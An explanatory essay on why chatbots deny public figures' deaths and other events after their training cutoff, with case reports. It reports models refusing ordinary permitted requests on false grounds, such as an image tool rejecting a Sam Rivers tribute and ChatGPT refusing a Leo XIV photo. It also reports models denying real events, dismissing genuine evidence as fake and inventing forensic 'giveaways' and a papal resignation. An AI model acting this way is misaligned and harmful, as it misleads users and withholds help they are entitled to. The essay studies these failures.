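# Why language models deny the deaths of public figures and other events after their training data ends

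## What the behaviour is and why a model's knowledge is out of date

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn about the world from text that stops at a certain date. People use them for months or years after that date. When a user mentions an event from that period, such as the death of a well-known person, some models answer that it did not happen.

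In an invented example, a user tells an assistant that she has been playing Elsa Varnholt's early records since the singer died last week, and asks which album to try next. The assistant suggests one, then adds that Varnholt is alive and that the user has probably seen a hoax. She pastes in an obituary from a national newspaper. The assistant expresses shock at how convincing the fake is and advises her to check a reliable source.

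The assistant's first reply is a *denial*, in which the model tells a user that an event she reported did not happen. Its reply to the obituary is *disbelief*, which covers both expressing shock or suspicion and rejecting evidence as fake. In an *outdated answer*, by contrast, the model states something that was true when its training text ended as if it were still true, and nobody has contradicted it. The assistant would have given an outdated answer if the user had only asked where Varnholt lives and it had named a town.

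Ignorance fully explains why a model gives an outdated answer, but not why it denies a death. If the training text ends in January, it contains no obituary for a singer who dies in March, but it would contain none if the singer had lived, so the missing obituary isn't evidence either way. A model that lacks the information could reply that the death may have happened after its training ended. A model that denies the death is treating outdated information as current. Ignorance explains even less well why a model disbelieves a report of the death, because the conversation then contains the missing fact.

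An outdated answer can be hard to distinguish from a denial. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of how recent a model's knowledge is, gives the example of a model that is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and answers that he is still alive as of 2025. Foreman died on 21 March 2025. The question assumes his death without stating it, so the answer contradicts the user only by implication. The paper adds that its automatic grader might mark such an answer as correct, since it is reasonable given what the model learned in training.

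### How training fixes what a model knows

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The model's *stored knowledge* is what its weights retain from this process. In the second stage, *fine-tuning*, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes the same two stages in its Transparency Hub and calls the second one post-training.

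Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Anthropic promises software developers in its *Models overview* that model versions with the same date in their name are identical on every platform and do not change. The weights contain no list of living people that an engineer could update when somebody dies. To add a year of news, the developer would have to train the model further. Pęzik and colleagues explain that this seldom happens because it is impractical for very large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model had already learned. Developers therefore mostly provide newer knowledge by releasing a newer model.

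### Why one model has several dates

The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model has no dependable knowledge from training. For most models, this date is approximate. A *post-cutoff event* is anything that happened after it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, has two cutoff dates. Anthropic's *System prompts*, which publishes the standing instructions for models in the Claude apps, gives its "reliable knowledge cutoff date" as the end of January 2025. Anthropic uses this term for the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The support page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the model's "training data cutoff", the end of the wider range of data it was trained on, as July 2025. For February to July 2025, the training data therefore contained some text, but not enough to depend on. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned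 of a death in April 2025, or it may have learned only from the decades of earlier writing in which that person was alive.

The final months of training data may be thin because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. If a politician dies two weeks before the last text is collected, the data will contain a few days of obituaries and many years of articles that describe her as living and in office. Pęzik and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that new collections of web pages contain much outdated material and that developers do not remove all the duplicates, so a model's effective cutoff is earlier than its official one.

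A reader who finds a published date still has to work out whether it is the model's reliable cutoff or the end of its training data. The support page lists August 2025 as the training data date for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A later edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists August 2025 as the model's reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end of its training data.

Pęzik and colleagues tried to measure cutoffs by testing models' answers. They collected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, and kept only those that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. They asked more than thirty models all of these questions, told each model to write "I don't know" when it lacked the answer, and used another model to score the answers from 0 to 2. They then put each model's scores in date order and used a statistical procedure to look for sudden, lasting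 drops.

For some models, the final drop came close to the developer's declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025, fell from an average of 0.93 to 0.05 in December 2024. The match was worse for GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI declares a cutoff in mid-2024, but the measured drop came in September 2023, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. A model's own statement about its cutoff is evidently a poor guide to where its knowledge ends.

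Many models also showed an earlier, smaller drop, which Pęzik and colleagues tentatively attribute to separate phases of training. But their results place such a drop in February 2023 for models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the cause may lie as much in the questions, or in web text that all these companies use, as in any one company's training. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because a model that declines to answer scores as badly as one that has nothing stored.

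The refusals are still relevant to denial. On questions about events after the last drop, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99 per cent of the time, while the same company's small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13 per cent of the time. Both lacked dependable knowledge of the period, and Pęzik and colleagues attribute such differences in refusal to post-training. None of the questions tested how a model responds when a user reports an event, so the figures measure guessing rather than denial. But they make it hard to argue that a cutoff forces a model to answer as though it knew.

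A model may also know about some events after its declared cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers publish the date to warn users, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may describe only pretraining, while preference data gathered afterwards for fine-tuning adds small amounts of newer information. In the paper's example, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 was asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When its instructions said that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. The paper concedes that this may have been a lucky guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. If it was not a guess, the model had stored the date but did not give it until the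 instructions stated a later cutoff.

A model's stored knowledge must end by its release date, because its weights no longer change after that. It becomes unreliable earlier, and how much earlier varies. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure about Claude Opus 5, puts the last collection of training data in July 2026 and the model's release on the European market on 23 July. The model's reliable cutoff, however, is the end of May. Some of the later data may not have been news, since the training data also includes computer code, mathematics, synthetic text and users' conversations.

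### What a system prompt and a search tool add

A model can get later facts in two ways without a change to its weights. The first is a *system prompt*, which is text that the developer, or a company building on the model, places before every conversation to give the model facts and instructions. The user normally does not see it. In the Claude apps, it supplies the current date, details of Anthropic's products and guidance on behaviour, including how to treat reports of recent events.

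A system prompt can also describe an event that happened after the model's cutoff. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French edition of that model's prompt page, contains a notice about two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June because of United States export controls, and restored it on 1 July. These events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so Anthropic wrote the dates into the prompt and told Opus 5 not to deny the suspension. A company can do this for a handful of events that it expects users to raise, but not for every actor, athlete and head of state who might die while the model is in service.

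Anthropic's updates to its system prompt apply to the Claude website and apps but not to the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. Those companies write their own system prompts or use none. Without a system prompt, the model may not have the current date and must then infer it from clues in the conversation.

A *web search tool* is a function that the model can call to fetch current pages. The model first writes a search query. Software outside the model runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model then writes its reply. In the Varnholt case, a search for the singer's name would have returned the obituaries before the assistant replied.

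For that to happen, the product has to include a search tool, the tool has to be on, and the model has to use it. Users of the Claude apps can switch web search off in their settings, and according to a recent edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* an administrator can disable it for a whole organisation. Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date, or may retrieve incomplete results. A passing remark, such as the user's mention of Varnholt's death before asking about an album, does not look like a question about the news.

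Even when a search succeeds, the results conflict with the older information in the model's weights, because searching only adds text to the conversation. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. An assistant can retrieve an obituary and still call it fake, so a search tool provides missing information more reliably than it stops the model from denying that information.

### From cutoff to use

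The period of events that a model can wrongly deny starts at its training cutoff and grows for as long as the model is in use. Its length is the delay between cutoff and release plus the time since release, so readers can calculate it for particular models from published dates.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, and Forlini's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported the launch in Fortune the same day. The model's knowledge was already 54 days out of date at launch, counting from the end of May.

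The gap between a model's training cutoff and the present keeps growing after release, as Claude Opus 4.7 shows. Its first prompt, reproduced in an earlier edition of Anthropic's *System Prompts*, is dated 16 April 2026, 75 days after the model's cutoff at the end of January. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the prompt page, includes an update dated 9 November 2026. By then Anthropic described the model as belonging to an earlier generation, but it was still available to people who preferred it. Its cutoff was still the end of January, so the gap had reached 282 days, 207 of them since the first prompt. Between 30 October and 9 November Anthropic changed the prompt's list of current products from Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the model's weights stayed the same.

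The gap for Sonnet 4.5 grew longer still. Its version name carries the date 29 September 2025. Anthropic's support page still listed it in the app's model selector, due for retirement "soon", when the page also listed Opus 4.7. That was no earlier than about mid-April 2026.

| Model | Reliable cutoff (end of month) | Date of comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026, release | 54 days |
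| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 16 April 2026, first prompt | 75 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 9 November 2026, prompt update | 282 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 29 September 2025, version date | 241 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | mid-April 2026 or later, still on offer | at least about 440 days |

Faster releases would shorten only part of this gap. For Opus 4.7, nearly three quarters of the gap in November came from people continuing to use an existing model.

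### What kinds of evidence there are

The dates explain why a model lacks the news, but other evidence is needed to show whether it then denies the news, how often and why. Reports of single conversations can establish that denial and disbelief occur, and in what words, but not how common they are. Measuring the rate requires audits, in which testers put a fixed set of questions to the assistants that the public uses. Experiments can get closer to causes. Some test which year a model treats as the current one, and others present a statement that conflicts with its stored knowledge to see which prevails. The history of true and false death reports helps show how much doubt such a report deserves and for how long. Studies of users can measure how a confident error affects their trust. The instructions that developers publish show which failures they have noticed and what they want models to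 do instead, but not whether models follow them.

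## Case reports: deaths that models denied

Journalists and ordinary users have published conversations in which a chatbot denied a famous person's death. Some took place within hours of the death, and one about ten months after it. In the first hours, a chatbot that reads the news may find both true and false reports. Months later, a single search would confirm the death, so a chatbot that still denies it probably has not searched or has not accepted what it found.

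### Within hours: Grok and Perplexity on Charlie Kirk

A gunman shot and killed the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. Videos of the shooting spread on X (formerly Twitter). Anyone on X can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and get a public reply, and many people do this to check facts.

Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* recounts Grok's replies to users that Wednesday. When one user asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok replied that Kirk "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and would survive easily. When another objected that the bullet had hit Kirk in the neck, Grok called the footage "a meme video with edited effects". Pressed again, it replied that Kirk was just debating, that the shot was a comic effect, and that he was "fine and active as ever".

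The footage was real. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues analysed several of the videos and found no sign of manipulation, according to *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star.

Grok's earliest replies may have come before anyone had confirmed the death, but later ones came after, and two of them dismissed confirmation that was mentioned in the exchange itself. Engadget found one in which Grok wrote that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, then described this as a meme that seemed to be satire. Primetimer recorded another in which a user asked why the FBI would confirm a death that had not happened, and Grok answered that the FBI was not involved and that the shot was fictional.

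Grok's answers also reversed. Futurism reported that its replies eventually stated that official statements had confirmed Kirk's death. By Thursday morning, a reply to another user stated that Kirk was "alive and active as of today" and that Fox, CNN and the New York Times showed no such event. Yet Engadget reported that Grok was treating the killing as real that same morning. Both accounts can be true, because Grok generates each reply from the posts in that thread and whatever it retrieves, without carrying over a conclusion from other threads. Two people can therefore get opposite answers on the same morning. The reversal probably shows inconsistency between conversations more than a change within one.

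Perplexity, a search engine that answers questions with a language model, also ran an automated account on X. On 11 September the account replied to a post about the killing, saying the post contained misinformation "as Charlie Kirk is still alive". NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) records the reply. CBS News reported that in another post, since deleted, the account called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on the death was fabricated.

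A training cutoff cannot fully explain these denials. No model in use that week could have had Kirk's death in its weights, but Grok was also taking in live posts, as another of its errors shows. It told users that the suspected gunman was Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah, and credited the claim to CNN, the New York Times and Fox News. NewsGuard found that none of them had reported it. Mallinson is a 77-year-old retired banker who lives in Toronto and was there at the time. A fake account posing as a Fox television station in Reno had posted his name and photograph. The shooting was too recent to be in Grok's training data, so Grok almost certainly took his name from posts on X, and accurate reports of Kirk's death could have reached it the same way.

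According to AFP, people searching for news during a crisis often reach false conclusions on social media, which chatbots then repeat. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for socially responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that the models choose the most likely next words and do not check facts. If enough posts question a death, he said, a model may pick up on some of them. Conspiracy theorists were in fact posting that the video was AI-generated and the shooting staged. This explanation fits Grok's talk of edited videos well, but it fits less well with the reply that listed the confirmations and still called them a meme. Stored knowledge of Kirk as a living man may also have influenced that reply, but the published posts are not enough to separate the two influences.

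Grok had made a similar mistake five months earlier, when the actor Val Kilmer died on 1 April 2025. Hours after the news broke, it told users that there was "no credible evidence" of his death, the radio station 92.9 NiN reported in *Grok AI Falsely Claims Val Kilmer Alive* (2025), although Kilmer's daughter had confirmed the death and the New York Times had covered it. Grok cited Hollywood Life and Mediamass as having called it a hoax. If their pages dated from before Kilmer died, Grok had relied on outdated text to reject current reports.

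A denial made soon after a death may have causes other than conflicting posts. In *If This Is the Future, We're F**ked*, the columnist Carl Petersen (2026) describes trying to illustrate a tribute to Sam Rivers, the bassist of Limp Bizkit, hours after the news of Rivers's death broke. He uploaded a concert picture to an AI tool and asked for a pencil sketch with the caption "Sam Rivers 1977-2025". The tool refused, saying the request broke its terms of service. When he asked why, it replied that there was no indication that Rivers was dead. He gave it links to news articles and a press release from the band, but it refused again, saying the information was false. He eventually had the tool draw the picture without the dates and added them himself. Petersen does not name the tool, and it may not have been able to open his links.

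### Within days: Dick Cheney and Chuck Norris

Dick Cheney, the former American vice-president, died on the evening of Monday 3 November 2025, and news organisations around the world reported it the next morning. At about 11 a.m. on Wednesday, the columnist Gary Abernathy asked ChatGPT which day Cheney had died, only to check an answer he was almost sure of. Abernathy prints the whole conversation in *I asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died*.

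ChatGPT replied that Cheney had not died, and gave his date of birth. When Abernathy told it that it was wrong, it said that viral posts and memes had falsely claimed Cheney was dead, and that any such report he had seen was "almost certainly satire, a misinterpreted obituary, or misinformation circulating online". Abernathy then pasted a link to the New York Times story. ChatGPT answered that an internal error had stopped it from opening the page, and that there was no credible evidence from reputable sources that Cheney had died. It offered to check the major news outlets. Abernathy sent a link to a Newsweek article instead, and ChatGPT at once agreed that Cheney had died on 3 November, citing Reuters and other outlets.

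ChatGPT's offer to check suggests that it had not yet looked when it told Abernathy that no reputable source reported the death. It gave no link for its claim about viral memes, and may have invented the claim to explain why a user would believe something that contradicted its stored knowledge. The address of the failed link included the article's date and the words "dick-cheney-dead", which were some evidence of the death, but ChatGPT gave them no weight.

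Abernathy's conversation took place about 36 hours after the death, yet it looks much more like a cutoff error than Grok's replies about Kirk do. Nothing in ChatGPT's first answer came from that week's news, true or false. The time since a death is therefore only a rough guide to why a model denies it. Whether the model receives current text matters more, and it can lack that text on the second day as easily as in the tenth month.

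A case from 2026 is harder to classify. *The problem with Perplexity (and other AI assistants)* (2026), a post on the blog Playing in the World Game, describes how the blogger read on 20 March that the actor Chuck Norris had died and asked Perplexity whether the story was true or a hoax. Perplexity called it a hoax. The blogger then supplied several news reports and the family's statement on Norris's official Instagram account, but Perplexity kept insisting that no such announcement existed, that there were no reliable reports and that Norris was alive. It conceded the next morning.

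Perplexity is a search product, so it should have been able to find the current news. It may have failed to retrieve the new pages, or it may have retrieved them but given more weight to older ones. The blogger's summary does not show which happened, because it paraphrases Perplexity's denials ("You said, essentially") rather than quoting them.

### Weeks and months later: Charlie Kirk again

Other assistants denied Kirk's killing after it was no longer breaking news. In *Beware of feel-good fake and AI bloopers* (2025), the columnist Ruthie Blum describes asking ChatGPT for four false stories that had gone viral after the murder and that fact-checkers had later debunked. She recognised none of the four it gave her and asked whether they were real. ChatGPT replied that it had made them up, and that there were no real examples to list because Kirk "has not, in fact, been assassinated".

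She told ChatGPT that Kirk had died on 10 September, and it immediately apologised and agreed. But its first answer had accepted her premise and given her four invented rumours. If she had not questioned them, she would have seen no sign that the model was treating Kirk as alive. A search for outright denials would miss a conversation like this.

Petersen described a firmer denial in a column published on 3 January 2026. He had drafted an article about political reactions to the murders of Kirk and the film director Rob Reiner, and he asked ChatGPT how to tighten it. Kirk had been dead for three months, but ChatGPT told Petersen that "Charlie Kirk is alive" and that the article was unfit for publication unless he presented it as satire or fiction. It added that there was no public record of Reiner's murder and that Petersen's USA Today links from December 2025 appeared to be fabricated or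 "future-dated".

ChatGPT also told him that JD Vance was not the vice-president. Vance took office on 20 January 2025, so the model was apparently treating some earlier date as the present. A link dated December 2025 would then seem to come from the future. The date on the newspaper article was evidence that the model had the present date wrong, but the model treated it as a sign of forgery.

Petersen took Kirk's death for granted in his draft, much as the user in the Varnholt example did. He had not asked whether Kirk was dead. It is unclear from his account whether search was on.

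The same denial appeared in Leo, the Brave web browser's built-in assistant, which offers models from several companies. In the thread *Inaccurate information presented by Brave Leo AI* on Brave's community forum, a user complained that Leo, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, claimed that Kirk had not been assassinated. A Brave staff member replied that this was a recurring problem with some of the models. The staff had reproduced it in the official chat services for Claude and for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Brave's own software is therefore unlikely to have caused the error.

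According to the reply, Brave's version of Sonnet had a cutoff of July 2025. That matches Sonnet 4.5, whose version date is 29 September, so the exchange probably took place at least 19 days after the killing. The staff member understood why the model lacked the news, but was "not sure why the models are so 100% adamant" that the user was mistaken. Brave was about to change its system prompt to reduce the problem, and the staff member expected the next version of Sonnet to solve it. New training data would teach the model about Kirk's death, but not about the deaths of public figures after the new version's cutoff.

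### Six to ten months later: Pope Francis and Leo XIV

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. On 31 October, more than six months after the death, a journalist asked ChatGPT about Leo and got the false answer that there had never been a pope of that name. National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI* (2025) describes this exchange and two that the journalist's colleagues at the Catholic broadcaster EWTN had with ChatGPT.

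One colleague was looking for information about the Catholic organisation Opus Dei when ChatGPT referred to Francis as the current pope. When the colleague corrected it, ChatGPT replied that "Pope Leo XIV does not exist" and that Francis was still pope "as of right now (October 2025)", since there had been no resignation, conclave or papal death. It added that anyone who had mentioned Leo to the colleague was joking or using a fictional scenario, confusing a rumour or prophecy with fact, or misinformed.

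ChatGPT had the right month but still denied the event, treating its lack of any record of a conclave as proof that none had taken place. Its three explanations all attributed the mistake to people, as did its explanations to Abernathy a few days later. It did not mention in either conversation that its own information might be out of date.

The other colleague told ChatGPT that people were accusing it of claiming that Francis was alive. It answered that he was alive, but had resigned earlier in the year because of poor health. It said that the cardinals had then elected Leo XIV on 8 May 2025, and that Francis was living quietly in the Mater Ecclesiae Monastery in the Vatican. Of these claims, only the election was true. ChatGPT correctly gave Leo's name, his birth name and the date of his election, so ignorance of the new pope does not explain the mistake.

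The model had apparently combined outdated information that Francis was alive with the new fact that Leo was pope, and invented a resignation to reconcile them. It may have drawn on the case of Benedict XVI, who resigned in 2013 and then lived in that same monastery. This error is harder for a reader to catch than a flat denial, because the answer gives the new pope's name and election date correctly.

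ChatGPT corrected itself after the journalist told it to look Leo up online. When asked why it had denied his existence earlier, it answered that it had first relied on built-in knowledge that ended in June 2024 and only then searched the web. A model's explanation of its own earlier answer is generated text like any other, not a record of what happened inside the model. But this explanation fits the sequence of events, since ChatGPT gave the right answer once it searched.

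The journalist also tried other assistants on 31 October. Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, denied that Leo existed, while Perplexity and Google's Gemini identified him immediately. The article gives cutoffs of January 2025 for Claude and early 2024 for DeepSeek, but does not quote their answers or specify whether their search tools were on. National Catholic Register describes ChatGPT's results as "hit or miss", and some users who asked it to name the pope got the right answer.

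Such variation within one product may come from the search tool. The magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about a different event, and the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked about it soon afterwards and got a different kind of answer. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web, So Why Don't They* argues that OpenAI probably had not retrained the model in that time, and that ChatGPT more likely decides inconsistently when to search. If so, the model always lacks the news because of its old training cutoff, but users see the effect only when it does not search.

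A model's launch date does not establish which events it has information about. The Register assured paying ChatGPT users that their model, GPT-5, had information about Leo because OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025, after his election. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out even later, and its reliable cutoff falls before Francis died. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-5 would settle the question, but the article does not give it, although it gives one for each of the models that failed.

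The longest interval in these cases is about ten months. In February 2026 an Irish columnist described wanting a comic gift for a devout relative, a photograph in which Leo XIV took the place of her husband. The Irish Times' *My AI chatbot tried to gaslight me* follows the conversation with ChatGPT from there:

1. The columnist asked ChatGPT to replace the man in the photograph with the pope. It produced a picture of a stranger in papal robes.
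2. The columnist pointed out that this was not Leo. ChatGPT agreed, but added in bold type that there was no Leo XIV, and offered Leo XIII, who died in 1903.
3. The columnist replied that Leo XIV was the current pope. ChatGPT wrote that it needed to correct this "gently but clearly", and that the current pope was Francis.
4. The columnist wrote in capital letters that Francis was dead, and that he had died in 2025. ChatGPT answered that in "verified real-world history" he had not, and that it could not present false facts as real.

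ChatGPT never gave way. A teenager took over and produced the picture, though the column does not explain how. ChatGPT's last reply is the most revealing, because it claimed that a statement about 2025 was verified while showing no knowledge of that year's most prominent religious news. It also cited a rule about honesty to refuse a correct request, the same reason given by the tool that would not put dates under Sam Rivers's portrait.

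### What persuaded the models, and who published the results

The conversations that include a clear attempt at correction differ in what the user offered and in how the model responded.

| Death | Time since death | Product | What the user offered | Did it give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Rivers | Hours | Unnamed image tool | News links and the band's press release | No |
| Dick Cheney | About 36 hours | ChatGPT | One link that failed, then one that worked | Yes, at the second link |
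| Chuck Norris | About a day or less | Perplexity | News reports and the family's statement | Not until the next morning |
| Charlie Kirk | Later in 2025 | ChatGPT | A plain correction with the date | Yes, at once |
| Pope Francis | Six months | ChatGPT | A request to search for Leo XIV | Yes |
| Pope Francis | About ten months | ChatGPT | Two plain corrections | No |

Retrieval seems to have mattered more than argument. ChatGPT changed its answers about Cheney and Leo when it retrieved current web pages. Petersen's links had no effect, possibly because the software could not open them and so received only the web addresses.

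Plain corrections worked for Blum but not for the Irish columnist, though neither was obviously more forceful. ChatGPT may have checked the news before it agreed with Blum, or it may have agreed because she sounded certain, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. A model that agrees because the user sounds certain would also accept a false report that a living person had died.

People published these conversations because the denials surprised them. A user who mentions a death and gets a sensible reply has little reason to write about it, so the number of published denials doesn't show how many conversations go wrong. Reports of correct answers come mostly from people who set out to test the assistants. On 2 March 2026, for instance, a reviewer asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise the previous 48 hours of news on the reported death of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. According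 to Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (2026), all three described it, though ChatGPT added speculation that its sources did not support and Gemini got the time of the strike wrong by five minutes. The reviewer's question gave the date and asked which sources had confirmed the death, so it was practically an instruction to search, unlike Petersen's draft or the request for a picture of the pope.

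A search for public reports of models denying deaths from 2026 turns up little beyond the Norris exchange. Newer models may deny deaths less often or search the web more readily. Editors may also no longer consider a chatbot's mistake about a dead celebrity newsworthy.

The accounts also provide little information about the models now in use, because they usually name a product and not the model behind it. ChatGPT ran different models for paying and non-paying users in October 2025, and Abernathy, Petersen and the Irish columnist don't say which one answered. The Register and the Brave thread come closest to identifying the model, but the models they name date from 2025 or earlier.

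## Case reports: other events, and the date itself

Chatbots have denied a military raid, an attempted assassination and the release of a film, and several have denied the current year. Death hoaxes therefore cannot be the whole explanation for these denials, though they might explain why a model doubts a death, since the text it learns from contains many false reports of famous people dying.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro and the shooting of Donald Trump

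On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked Perplexity and the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* relays the results.

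ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen." It wrote that Maduro was still in power and that the user had probably mixed up real events that people describe misleadingly online. It suggested that the confusion might have come from sensational headlines, social media misinformation, or sanctions or rhetoric mistaken for military action. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting or official records supported the question's premise, and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". It attributed any claims the user had seen to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

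Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake. A Slashdot reader who commented on the test wrote that Claude usually either says such an event is outside its knowledge and searches only when told to, or searches unprompted. Both responses allow that the user may be right, whereas ChatGPT flatly denied the event.

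The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, Columbia Journalism Review reports, so its information was about 15 months old. Perplexity's reference to late 2025 suggests it had much newer text, though none from that morning. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing on it, which could have left it relying on stale data. Perplexity's answer gave a date for its statement about Maduro's presidency, but its claim that no invasion had taken place was undated and false. Columbia Journalism Review is therefore generous in calling the answer technically accurate because it carried a date.

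Some of what people saw online that morning was fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that Google's AI tools had produced some of the viral pictures of Maduro under armed guard. The White House had confirmed the raid but released no official image of him in custody. A chatbot would have been right to doubt the viral pictures, but Wired's question included none, and the two chatbots denied the event itself.

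Marcus argues that language models are "inevitably stuck in the past" because training fixes what they contain. In his view, they correlate words without a stable picture of the world that they can revise, and the search tools developers add vary in reliability. This explains missing news and inconsistent answers well, but it explains less well why chatbots deny recent events instead of saying they don't know. Another Slashdot reader wrote that nobody would have complained if the chatbots had admitted to knowing nothing about recent events.

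ChatGPT did not make this error when Marcus tried it a couple of hours later, and he concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem. He believes that AI companies employ large numbers of people to correct such errors one at a time without disclosing it. A Slashdot reader got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that afternoon, and the Tow Center did from ChatGPT two days later. Either a patch or the inconsistent searching that the Tow Center suspects would explain these results. Somebody would have had to ask ChatGPT the same question many times within the same hour to tell which explanation was right.

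The problem may also have lasted longer than one morning. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long argument with ChatGPT about Maduro's capture. Unless that conversation took place in January, any patch had failed to reach every user.

Meta has acknowledged a similar failure. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, the company programmed its assistant, Meta AI, to give a generic reply to any question about the shooting. Engadget's *Meta explains why its AI claimed Trump's assassination attempt didn't happen* says Meta cited the confusion, conflicting information and conspiracy theories that circulate right after such an event. Users then complained that the assistant refused to discuss the shooting. Meta (2024) conceded that it should have updated the replies sooner, and that in a "small number of cases" the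 assistant had asserted that the shooting did not happen.

Meta called these answers hallucinations, the industry's usual word for false statements that a model generates. The word does not explain why the model produced this particular falsehood. MSPoweruser's *Meta AI says Trump's attempted assassination didn't happen. Then, it blames hallucination* gives a more informative detail, that the model behind the assistant had a cutoff of December 2023, seven months before the shooting. Meta did not publish a count of the wrong answers, but its statement is rare confirmation from a developer, since most cases are known only from users' reports.

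### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The clearest record of a model's disbelief concerns the date. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its public release. He described the exchange on X, and BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reconstructs it.

Karpathy told Gemini that the year was 2025. The model, whose pretraining data apparently ended in 2024, insisted that it was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it.

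He then showed Gemini news articles, images and Google search results as proof. Gemini called all of it fake and accused him of making it with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-written and listed the "dead giveaways". It also cited tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs that an AI had generated them.

The material was genuine, so it contained no signs of fakery. Gemini had produced forensic details to fit a conclusion it had already stated. Karpathy was not going to believe them, but someone less sure about a picture could easily mistake such a list for expert analysis.

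Karpathy eventually noticed he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched and confirmed the date and the headlines he had shown it, including one about a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It wrote "Oh my god", admitted that its "internal clock was wrong" and apologised for gaslighting him. It said it was suffering from "temporal shock", and expressed amazement at the stock market value of the chip company Nvidia and the result of that year's Super Bowl. As BusinessGhana points out, a model can write that it is shocked without feeling anything.

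The search confirmed the headlines that Karpathy had already supplied, and the model accepted them only when they came from the tool. This is somewhat reasonable, because users do lie to chatbots and forge screenshots. But without the tool, Karpathy had no way to get the model to accept the headlines.

The case may be less typical than it looks, because Karpathy thought that Google had given him an earlier version of the model with a stale system prompt, according to the fuller quotation in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* (2025). If that prompt stated an old date, Gemini was following its instructions when it first disputed the year, but the prompt would not have required it to claim to find signs of forgery in a real encyclopedia article. BusinessGhana doesn't mention the prompt and attributes the denial to the training data and the missing search tool.

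### Doubts in the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Google shows users a summary of it. These summaries can include doubts about the date that don't appear in the answer. They are an imperfect record, because summarising drops detail and the written reasoning may not reflect everything that shaped the answer.

An early example comes from *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum. A user who was fixing a computer script with Gemini 2.5 noticed that its reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future". When he asked about this, the model apologised and said that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away. He told it that this was the current date.

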